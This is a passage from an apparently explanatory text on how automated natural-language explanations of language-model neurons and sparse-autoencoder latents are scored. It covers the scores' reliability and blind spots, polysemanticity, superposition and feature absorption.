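Fuzzing does the same for individual tokens. Each text has marks around certain tokens, and the model has to decide whether those tokens fit the explanation. If the marks are around "about" and "men" in a text about football coaches, the model should answer no even though the text concerns football, because neither word names a position.

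Paulo and colleagues tested each explanation on 100 texts that activate the latent and 100 that do not. They drew the activating texts equally from ten bands of activation strength, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. The score is the proportion of right answers. Because the two groups are the same size, it is the average of the explanation's sensitivity, which is how often it correctly predicts that the latent is active, and its specificity, which is how often it correctly predicts that the latent is inactive. Guessing would give 0.5. The estimated cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 texts each is as follows:

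| Score | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, whole text at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The three scores measure somewhat different things. Over 800 explanations, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, but detection scores had only 0.44, since a model can recognise the right kind of text without knowing which token matters. One latent's explanation, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because it's easy to tell a marked web address from other marked text but hard to guess which part of the address activates the latent. In a smaller comparison, fuzzing scores matched human ratings most closely, at 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

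Paulo and colleagues used these scores to compare ways of writing explanations. Showing the explainer only the top-activating texts, as OpenAI had done, tended to produce explanations that were too narrow. For one latent, the explainer wrote "the concept of a buffer", which scored 0.74 on detection. When it saw texts from the whole range of activations, it added words like "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the score rose to 0.93. For another latent, the wider sample lowered the score. The top texts were clearly about food and leftovers, and an explanation based on them scored 0.89. From the wider sample, the explainer produced a vague remark about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. On average, explanations based on the wider sample scored slightly higher.

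Using a larger explainer improved scores only up to a point. The median fuzzing score was 0.70 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.76 with the 70-billion-parameter one and 0.75 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Explanations written by people also scored 0.75, on a sample of 100 latents. On simulation, the human explanations did better, with a median of 0.36 against 0.30 for Claude's. These may be about the best explanations one can get from a list of example texts, or the yes-or-no scores may be too coarse to distinguish better ones.

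In Llama 3.1 8B, the median detection score was 0.83 for latents of the residual stream but only 0.53 for neurons, even when the researchers counted a neuron as active only if it was among the 32 most active at a token. The neuron score was barely above the 0.51 they got by pairing units with random explanations. Yet Choi and colleagues' explanations of neurons in the chat version of the same model predicted activations far better than chance. The studies differ in several ways, but the choice of texts probably accounts for much of the gap. Choi and colleagues scored explanations on 20 top-activating texts and five random ones, and they warn that their explanations do not represent how a neuron behaves at lower activations.

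### Explainers and scores in 2026

Researchers still mostly use the 2023 format, but with newer models to write and score the explanations. Google's Gemini models are a common choice. For instance, *Group-SAE* (2024) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write explanations and to score them by detection and fuzzing.

Newer and older explainers can produce different explanations for the same unit. Neuronpedia, a website for looking up the units of many models, lists two explanations for one unit of GPT-2 Small, both written with OpenAI's prompt. GPT-4 Turbo wrote "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5 described a specific basketball player and, separately, patterns of repeated numerals. Neither explanation has a score, so a visitor cannot tell which is better without looking at the activations. In May 2025, Neuronpedia changed the prompt to show the explainer which output tokens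 the unit promotes and to discourage phrases such as "related to". An explanation written this way may combine a unit's label with part of its role, but a score based on activations tests only the label.

GPT-5's explanation covers two unrelated things, which a single short phrase could not do. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a procedure that produces a set of descriptions for each neuron instead of one. One model writes broad explanations from the top-activating texts, a second breaks them into their simplest parts, and a third groups the parts that belong together. A fourth then repeatedly rewrites each group's description, checking it against the neuron's activations.

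There is also new evidence on how far anyone can rely on an individual score. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same SAE latents repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They did this for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a small and a medium-sized open model. Their measure of reliability was the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

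reliability = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

This is 1 if every latent always gets the same score, and around 0 if its score in one run tells you nothing about its score in the next. (Estimates from a sample can come out slightly negative.)

Rewording the explanations made little difference to simulation scores, whose reliability stayed at 0.86 for Pythia and 0.93 for Apertus. But when the researchers drew a new random sample of activating texts from the same corpus, the reliability of simulation scores fell to −0.02 and −0.05. On the same test, reliability was 0.18 and 0.07 for detection and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing, though fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording changed. At least for simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring latents in one sample overlapped little or no more with the ten highest-scoring in another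 than expected by chance.

Average scores were more stable. On Pythia, the mean simulation score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across four quite different collections of text. An average can therefore be informative about a set of explanations even when the individual scores are mostly noise. Small differences between averages are still hard to interpret, because the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

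These results are for latents, and neurons could behave differently. But OpenAI scored each neuron on ten texts, so it seems likely that some neurons scored above 0.8 partly by luck and that others fell just short of it.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object to yes-or-no scoring on random texts because a random sample can miss the texts that activate a latent. OpenAI added top-activating texts for much the same reason. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that is active only on Socrates and Los Angeles. If these come up at one token in 10,000, a random sample will probably contain neither, and an explanation that mentions only Socrates will pass without a real test. Paulo and colleagues avoid this by using texts of which half activate the latent.

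Zhang and Wang also object to averages that treat all latents equally. In the SAEs they examined, which have between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, the ten that are active most often typically supply 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs. Zhang and Wang propose a score that accounts for each latent's share of the activation, and they report that the latents with the largest shares are systematically harder to interpret than the rest. An SAE could therefore have a good average score even though its explanations are worst for the latents that someone tracing an output would encounter most often.

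## Whether a high score shows that an explanation is true

An explanation is true as a label if the neuron is active on the texts the explanation describes and inactive on all others. A simulation score of 0.8 or more is evidence that this is roughly true, but only for the ten texts used to compute the score. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues tested some of OpenAI's best-scoring explanations on other texts, and the explanations did much worse than expected from their scores.

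### Tests built from the explanation

Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 of the 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose explanations scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each in a sentence. For the explanation "color-related words", one sentence was about a garden in shades of magenta. The researchers also searched a large corpus for words that activated each neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found that over 95% were valid, and removed the rest.

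They counted a neuron as active if its activation was above zero, and calculated:

precision = texts that fit the explanation and activate the neuron / texts that fit the explanation

recall = texts that fit the explanation and activate the neuron / texts that activate the neuron

Precision is low when an explanation is too broad, and recall (also called sensitivity) is low when it is too narrow. Precision averaged 0.64, so the neurons were inactive on about a third of the texts that their explanations described. Recall averaged 0.50, so the explanations missed half of the texts that activated the neurons. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. It was 0.00 when the researchers paired the explanations with random neurons, so GPT-4's explanations did contain information about their own neurons.

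Among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. A strong correlation was unlikely because the scores all lay in a narrow range, between 0.8 and 1. But someone who wanted reliable explanations would choose from this range, and the score would not help them choose within it.

The test is strict in some ways. Any activation above zero counts towards recall, so an explanation scores lower for missing weak activations that it may not have been meant to cover. GPT-3.5 also listed words without regard to how common they are. If a neuron is active on "red" and "blue" but not on "magenta", the explanation "color-related words" will have higher precision on ordinary text, where "magenta" is rare, than on such a list.

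The explanation "days of the week" was incomplete for one neuron. The neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it tended to be inactive on days that did not follow "on". Another neuron had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers replaced the adjectives in the test sentences with their opposites, so that a "negligible impact" became a "drastic impact", and the neuron was about as active as before. They found the same problem with opposites in at least six of the 100 explanations they inspected. Most of the texts that the explanations did not cover had no clear connection to them, although these texts often formed a coherent group of their own. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had higher precision (0.78) than the rest (0.62).

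Huang and colleagues also took 16 neurons with similar explanations and trained a simple classifier to predict from their activations whether a text fitted the explanation. This raised F1 to 0.73, but a classifier using 16 random neurons from one layer reached 0.69. With that many neurons, the explanations helped little in choosing which ones to use.

### The year 2001

Huang and colleagues give an example of a false explanation that can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "2000 and 2001". If both years are equally common, half the explanation's predictions of activity are wrong.

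Of the ten texts in OpenAI's procedure, the five top-activating ones all contain "2000", where the explanation is right. The error can show up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a proportion *p* of all texts do, the chance of this is:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

If "2001" occurs in one text in 1,000, the chance that five random texts include it is about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the explanation would get a perfect score with a good simulator. It would take almost 700 random texts to have an even chance of finding the error. In a test that starts from the explanation, about half of the texts would contain "2001", so five texts would expose the error 97% of the time.

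Better test texts can therefore fix this flaw, but only if they include texts that someone wrote or looked up because they fit the explanation. A slightly larger random sample would help little.

### Which scores notice a wrong explanation

The same weakness affects many other scores. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) begins with an example in which an image model is given pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One of its neurons is active on the first three, and the right explanation is "pet". The table gives four explanations' scores for precision, recall and overlap, which is the number of images that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

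| Explanation | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If a neuron activates on pets, the explanation "dog" scores as well as "pet" on precision, because dogs are pets, and "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, because all pets are animals. Many studies have nevertheless relied on a version of recall, by showing people the inputs that activate a neuron most and asking whether the explanation fits them.

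Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks for any score. They started with labels showing which inputs fit the correct explanation. In the missing-labels check, they deleted half of the positive labels at random, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra-labels check, they added about as many false positive labels as there were true ones, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases. They ran the checks on 18 scores, using units from image and language models as well as idealised units that matched a concept exactly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of the units.

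Only five scores passed, including F1, overlap and the Pearson correlation. The correlation fell for over 99% of the real units in both checks, but only when the researchers sampled the inputs uniformly. When they took half of the inputs from the most activating ones, as in OpenAI's procedure, it fell for only 60% of the units in the extra-labels check. Most of the false labels are on inputs that never enter the sample, which is the "2001" problem again. Oikarinen and colleagues think this problem explains why Huang and colleagues found such low F1 values for explanations with high simulation scores.

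They also tested the scores on units with a known function, such as those in a classifier's last layer. A score that ranked every correct explanation above every incorrect one would get 1. Correlation on uniform samples got 0.88, the best result. Correlation on a mix of top-activating and random inputs got only 0.66, about the same as recall alone.

Detection and fuzzing use balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which also failed the extra-labels check. Suppose a latent is active on one text in 1,000, and its explanation covers those texts plus an equal number of others. The explanation's sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is about 0.999, so its balanced accuracy is about 0.9995, even though half of its predictions of activity are wrong. When a unit is rarely active, even a small error rate on the inactive texts can produce more false positives than true positives.

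F1 would be only 0.67 in this example, which would reveal the error, but measuring it on a uniform sample takes many texts. If a unit is active on one text in 10,000, a sample needs about 100,000 texts to include ten that activate it. Testing on texts generated to fit the explanation takes fewer, but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this test, used alone, makes the opposite mistake of favouring explanations that are too narrow, because it has no labels for texts outside the generated set. Huang and colleagues avoided this by also searching for texts that activated the neuron.

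### The choice of corpus

A large sample can still mislead if all of it comes from one kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at sentences that activated single units of BERT. Each of their "neurons" is one of the 768 entries in BERT's final vector for a marker at the start of each sentence, rather than a neuron in an MLP block. They used more than 600,000 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

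In the Quora dataset, the sentences that most activated unit 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, they began with a date and described an event. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. An explainer that saw only one of these datasets would probably write a confident explanation, and a score based on the same dataset would confirm it.

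Pairs of annotators looked at the top ten sentences for 25 units, and both found a pattern in 80% of cases. A unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, so unit 221 was not unusual. The annotators also looked at the sentences that lay furthest along random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 entries, and both found a pattern for 82% of these directions. When the ten sentences were picked at random, both found a pattern in 14% of cases. A clear pattern in the top texts is therefore weak evidence that a unit means anything in particular.

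According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, this happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble each other. The four collections also occupy mostly separate regions, so a different kind of sentence lies at the far end in each one. The annotators added further error, because some were much readier than others to see a pattern. Some patterns were real, though. For about 2% of the combinations of a unit and a common word, far more than expected by chance, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the activation rose in all four collections.

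Recent results suggest that an explanation's score depends heavily on the text used to test it. When van der Ben and colleagues scored the same SAE latents on four collections of text, the reliability of simulation scores was only 0.03 for Pythia-160M and 0.16 for Apertus-8B. For detection scores, it was 0.15 and 0.41. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a latent for program code will rarely activate on Wikipedia. But that doesn't explain the variation between the Pile and C4, which are both large collections of general web text. The ten latents with the highest simulation scores on one overlapped with the top ten on the other less than would be expected by chance. Drawing a new random sample from a single collection changed the results about as much, so researchers probably need to write and score explanations on larger samples as well as on several kinds of text.

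### Explanations of random networks

Even a true explanation may not describe anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. In one version they replaced every weight, including the embeddings, with random numbers of a similar size. In another they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest, and in a third they used the model as it was before training.

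A language model explained 100 latents from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers by researchers at Anthropic had found that scores separated trained networks from random ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues ran the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurred, so "cat" had a different vector every time it appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance. Fuzzing can therefore distinguish structure from noise, but some of the structure that raises scores is present before training.

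That structure is mostly in the text. A random network still gives each token its own embedding, and its layers can preserve the differences between embeddings without having learned anything. An SAE can then find a latent that is active only on "cat". The explanation "the word 'cat'" would be true, and its high score would be correct.

Heap and colleagues supported this reading by measuring how far each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token *t* in its top texts, the measure is the entropy:

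*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ

A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if latents in later layers stood for more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, because a latent that is active on eight unrelated words can have the same entropy as one active on eight words for sadness.

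Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned. Using more or better texts would not fix this, since the explanations may already be correct. Their result covers one family of models, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models. They recommend routinely running the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights as well, and developing measures of how abstract the latents are.

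### Scores that ignore the explanation

If the test texts give away the answers, a high score is only weak evidence that the explanation is true. In the October preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found such giveaways in several public collections of tests.

The clearest case is the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for an SAE of GPT-2 Small. Chen examined these tests for 500 random latents. Each test usually has 20 texts that activate the latent and five that do not, with some tokens marked in each text. Neuronpedia's program had cut the activating texts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the strongest activation was on the ninth token in 91% of them. The program almost always marked the token with the strongest activation. In the other texts, it marked a fixed set of positions that almost never included the ninth token.

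One can therefore do the test without using the explanation or even the words of the text, by answering yes whenever the ninth token has a mark. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. Counting the marks worked nearly as well, at 0.969, because the non-activating texts had an average of 3.6 marks and the activating ones had 1.9.

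The figure of 0.979 depends on marks that Chen reconstructed from the program's code, because Neuronpedia stored the language models' answers but not the marks. Chen also had to infer which version of the code had been in use. If the marks in the non-activating texts had been at random positions instead, about a fifth of those texts would have had a mark on the ninth token, and the rule's accuracy would have been 0.880. This is still higher than 0.838, but the rule would have beaten the language model in only 523 of 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. This uncertainty does not affect the rule that counts marks, because that rule does not use their positions.

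Chen also found little sign that the language models used the ninth token. In a smaller set of 50 latents, three models were each tested on 16 texts for which relying on the ninth token would give the wrong answer. Each accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating texts that had no mark on that token, and rejected all five non-activating texts that had one. It is less clear whether the models used the number of marks. They were more accurate on latents where counting marks worked well, but those latents may have been easier.

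To see whether the explanations mattered, Chen built a cleaner test from ordinary web text, cutting 64-token passages so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. Predicting activity at the centre of every passage then gave a correlation of 0.003 with the real activations. Two language models simulated 49 latents on these passages, once with the right explanations and once with the explanations shuffled between latents. The models were the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of generating text.

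| Simulator | Right explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

The shuffled explanations were almost useless, so the real explanations do carry information about the latents. Jev had averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's original texts, and 44 of the 49 latents scored lower on the new passages. But the latents stayed in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73. A test that Chen had specified in advance did not show that the giveaway had changed the ranking, though with one simulator and 49 latents it could have missed a partial change. The new passages also differed from the original texts in length and in the mix of active and inactive texts, so the giveaway may not account for the whole drop in scores.

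OpenAI's data from 2023 have a related weakness. On a sample of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160. The published files list each neuron's five top-activating texts first, and predicting activity throughout those five texts gives 0.227. GPT-4 did not see the texts in this order, so it could not have exploited it. But a simulator could beat GPT-4's score by recognising which texts activate a neuron, without knowing which words in them do so. Jev scored 0.197 with GPT-4's explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones, so the explanations made a difference here too.

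Researchers can repair these flaws fairly easily. Cutting the texts at random points removes the clue given by the position of the peak. For fuzzing, Chen suggests giving each non-activating text the marks of a randomly chosen activating one, so that the marks alone carry no information. Chen did not build such a test. A repair can also introduce a new clue. EleutherAI's current program no longer centres the texts by default, but it always marks the same position in the non-activating ones, and a rule based on that position reached 0.978. Chen therefore recommends reporting, next to every score, the best result that anyone can get without the explanation.

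### Vague explanations and formal ones

Someone has to decide what an ambiguous explanation means before it can be scored, and no collection of texts can settle that. Huang and colleagues give as examples the many explanations that contain "related to", and the explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". The latter could mean that the neuron is active only on full stops, or that it is also active on other marks, such as question marks, but less often. Suppose the neuron is active only on full stops, and a test contains equal numbers of full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. The explanation's precision is then 1 on the narrow reading and one third on the broad one. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their test, so their average F1 of 0.56 understates the problem.

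OpenAI's worry about using GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator applies here too, because the score won't reveal an ambiguity in the explanation if both interpret it the same way. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement self-referential because language models both write and grade the explanations, and there is no set of correct explanations to compare them with. Their software shows researchers where several explainers and several scores agree, and prompts them to inspect doubtful cases. They acknowledge that explainers may also agree because they share biases.

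Huang and colleagues consider restricting explainers to a more precise kind of English. But because readers would need training to interpret it, the researchers think an existing formal language, such as a programming language, may be better. The explanation "days of the week" could become a short program that returns "active" if the previous word is "on" and the current word is in a list of weekdays and internet companies. Anyone could run it on millions of texts without a simulator and see exactly which words it covered. An error like the one about "2001" would be easy to find.

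Many concepts have no obvious short program. A program can easily specify weekdays or spellings but not sarcasm, and one that asked a language model whether a text was sarcastic would reintroduce the vagueness that a formal language is meant to remove. OpenAI's table of average activations for each token is already a simple formal explanation, and it works best for neurons that respond to single words. A formal language would probably help most with neurons like these, which are also the easiest to describe in English.

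## Neurons that mix concepts and concepts spread over neurons

Even when better tests can expose a false explanation, there may be no short phrase that describes the neuron accurately. A polysemantic neuron is active for several unrelated things, so an explanation that names only one of them is incomplete. A separate problem is that some concepts are distributed, meaning that many neurons represent them jointly, so no single neuron's explanation describes how the model represents them.

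A neuron can mix concepts without those concepts being spread over several neurons, and vice versa. Suppose one neuron is active on months and on hotels, and no other neuron is active on either. The neuron is polysemantic, but "months and hotels" would be a true and complete explanation of it. Now suppose ten neurons are all active only on texts about tennis, and later layers use the sum of their activations. "Tennis" is a true explanation of each, but someone who removed one of these neurons would take away only a tenth of the signal and might conclude that the neuron does not matter.

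In language models the two obstacles probably occur together most of the time, and the usual explanation for this is superposition.

### Three features in two neurons

Researchers use the word "feature" for anything a network represents, such as the topic of tennis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the word hard to define in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They settled on a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that this definition is slightly circular. In their account, each feature has a direction, a list of how much it adds to each neuron's activation. When several features are active at once, their directions add up.

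In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions have to overlap. This overlap causes both obstacles, polysemantic neurons and distributed features. For example, two neurons could represent three features, with months as (1, 0), hotels as (0, 1) and tennis as (0.7, 0.7). Neuron 1 is then polysemantic because it is active for both months and tennis, and tennis is distributed across both neurons.

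A neuron in a later layer can still detect tennis by adding the two activations, subtracting 1 and setting any negative result to zero:

| Active features | Neuron 1 (*n*₁) | Neuron 2 (*n*₂) | max(0, *n*₁ + *n*₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hotels | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tennis | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Months and hotels | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is a false alarm. If a text is about booking a hotel for June, the detector is active even though the text doesn't mention tennis, and it is more active than it was for tennis itself. Tennis at a strength of about 1.43 would also produce the activations (1, 1), so no detector that uses only these two neurons can tell the two cases apart.

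The false alarm does little harm if the features are rare. Suppose each is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others. Months and hotels then coincide on one token in 10,000, while tennis is active on one in 100, so there is about one false alarm for every 100 correct detections. If each feature were active on half of all tokens, there would be one for every four. In return for these errors, the network represents a third feature without needing a third neuron. (In real text, months and hotels coincide more often than chance, so a network would do better to overlap features that seldom appear together.)

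*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that a network can recover features imperfectly, as long as the errors are small enough not to disrupt its later computations. Rare features are therefore natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less with others. This makes it harder to find a rare and dangerous behaviour by reading neuron explanations, because a feature that is seldom active is among the least likely to have its own neuron.

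The overlap between tennis and months is also unusually large because the example has only two neurons. Elhage and colleagues point to a mathematical result that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a space with 6,400 dimensions, one for each neuron in a layer of GPT-2 XL, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/80, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. One active feature would then make many others appear very slightly active, and a threshold like the one in the detector could remove most of this interference. If hundreds of features were active together, the interference would add up and become harder to remove.

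### What an explainer would miss

In the example, both neurons are less active on tennis than on their other feature, so an explainer given only top-activating texts would label neuron 1 "months" and neuron 2 "hotels". Neither explanation mentions tennis, although the model represents tennis and later layers can use it. Someone who read all the explanations would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

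A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that a rotation can also make a neuron respond to several features. Suppose two neurons carry only two features, in the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features are perpendicular, so the next layer can recover each one perfectly with a sum or a difference. Rotating the activations would give each feature its own neuron. No rotation can do this for three features in two neurons.

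### Superposition in small networks

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition arises through ordinary training. They trained a small network to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them, with a ReLU at the end. When the features were active most of the time, the network used one number for each of the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposites, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0). This works because reading one feature of a pair while the other is active gives a negative number, which the ReLU turns into zero. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with directions forming a pentagon.

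They also found that small networks could compute absolute values while the inputs were in superposition. This led them to suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, explaining a language model's neurons is a bit like explaining the pixels of a compressed image. But the networks in these experiments are tiny and the features are artificial, and Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear how far the results apply to real models.

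*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that, for certain families of simple yes-or-no tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute every task in the family than a layer needs to store the answers. A layer may therefore be able to store more features than it can use in computation.

### Longer explanations

One way to handle polysemantic neurons is to write longer explanations. *NeuronScope*, for example, gives each neuron a set of descriptions. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* proposes describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, so neuron 1 would be described as "1 × months + 0.7 × tennis". This covers the neuron's weaker activity as well as its peaks.

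Another approach is to explain a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as Choi and colleagues did for Llama's neurons. This helps only if the neuron's two meanings have opposite signs.

Even when split by sign, the explanations can miss why a neuron matters to the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared some of Choi and colleagues' explanations with their own reading of the activating texts, for neurons that help Llama 3.1 8B choose "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". The automatic explanation for the positive activations of one neuron in layer 30 is about the names of scholars, but Arora and colleagues saw that the neuron was active at the end of two names joined by "and", such as "Chen and Sandino". Two people take a plural verb, which is presumably why the neuron matters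 here. The same neuron is negative on plural forms in other languages, such as the German "werden", and splitting the explanation by sign hides this connection. Another neuron, in layer 17, has the explanation "words indicating qualities or categories", but according to Arora and colleagues it is active on plural nouns in several languages.

A more capable explainer might have noticed these patterns, but it would still struggle with concepts spread over many neurons. If tennis adds a little to the activations of 500 neurons, a complete explanation of each neuron would have to list tennis among many other small contributions. A reader would then have to combine 500 of these lists to find out how the model represents tennis.

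### Searching for directions that are easy to explain

OpenAI's team tried a different remedy in 2023. If the model stores concepts as directions, one can explain a direction instead of a neuron. The activation of a direction is a weighted sum of the activations of all the neurons in a layer, and a single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The paper by Bills and colleagues credits Leo Gao with the idea. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the search starts from a random direction and then repeats two steps:

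1. GPT-4 explains the current direction and simulates its activations from the explanation.
2. A program holds the simulated activations fixed and adjusts the weights so that the direction's real activations correlate better with them.

Ordinary scoring measures how well an explanation fits a neuron, but this method also adjusts the direction to fit the explanation. In layer 10, which the team used for comparison, the resulting directions scored an average of 0.718 on top-activating and random texts, whereas the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. The explanations therefore account for about 52% of the variation in the directions' activations, compared with 2% for the neurons. The directions' average was higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons.

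This is a large improvement, and because the explainer and the simulator were the same, it is evidence that the neurons themselves were part of the problem. But the search maximises the same score that is used to judge it, so 0.718 is not an independent check. A direction can also be easy to explain even if the model doesn't use it. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators, for example, saw clear patterns even in random directions. Nothing in the search makes a set of directions cover everything a layer represents, so the set could leave out the features that are hardest to put into words.

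The two-neuron example also has no direction that is active on tennis alone. To be inactive on months, a direction must have a weight of zero or less on neuron 1, and to be inactive on hotels, it must have a weight of zero or less on neuron 2. Its activation for tennis then can't be positive, so detecting tennis took a threshold as well as a direction.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

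A sparse autoencoder learns a whole dictionary of directions at once and has a threshold for each. If *a* is the list of activations that the SAE receives, which may come from an MLP layer or from the residual stream, it computes:

*f* = *g*(*W*_enc *a* + *b*_enc)

*â* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec

The first line is the encoder, which calculates each latent's activation. Its nonlinear function *g* is usually ReLU or something similar, and *b*_enc sets the thresholds. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the original activations as a sum of one direction per active latent. Training penalises the SAE for differences between *â* and *a* and for using many latents.

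An SAE with three latents could separate the features in the two-neuron example. The tennis latent would be the detector from the table, and the latents for months and hotels could be max(0, *n*₁ − *n*₂) and max(0, *n*₂ − *n*₁). Tennis activates its latent at 0.4, so a decoder direction of (1.75, 1.75) restores the original activations of (0.7, 0.7). The SAE rebuilds the activations exactly whenever a single feature is active at strength 1. But if months and hotels are active together, only the tennis latent is active, and the SAE produces (1.75, 1.75) instead of (1, 1).

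The difference is the reconstruction error. SAEs of language models have such errors too, and researchers who want to leave the model's output unchanged usually add the error back in. For example, Arora and colleagues treat it as an extra unit in circuits built from latents. The error has no explanation, so even perfect explanations of all the latents will leave out any part of a computation that runs through it. Neurons do not have this problem because they are parts of the model itself.

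Another difficulty is that the latents depend on the size of the dictionary. In a larger SAE, a latent for mathematics may split into separate ones for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found two latents in an SAE of Google's Gemma-2-2B that were active on tokens beginning with "l", one for the lower-case letter and the other for the capital. They do not consider this splitting a serious problem, because both latents are easy to identify and a researcher may sometimes prefer the finer distinction. But it means that a model has no single correct list of latents.

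### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues found a more troubling kind of error, which they call absorption. In another Gemma SAE, a latent seemed to detect tokens starting with "s", with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on nearly all the "s" words in a sample prompt but not on "short", where a second latent that responds to variants of "short" was active instead.

They checked whether the "short" latent was representing "starts with S" in place of the main latent. They trained a probe to find the direction in the model's activations that represents "starts with S". The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on the word "short" this latent was about five times as active as the main latent typically was, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Setting it to zero affected the model's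 ability to name the first letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction and repeated the test, the effect largely disappeared.

The sparsity penalty explains this. The word "short" always starts with "s", so an SAE with a separate latent for each feature would need to activate both to represent the word. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and both are active at strength 1. Two separate latents would have a total activation of 2, while a single latent whose direction combines the two could reconstruct the model's activations equally well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. A penalty on total activation therefore favours the combined latent.

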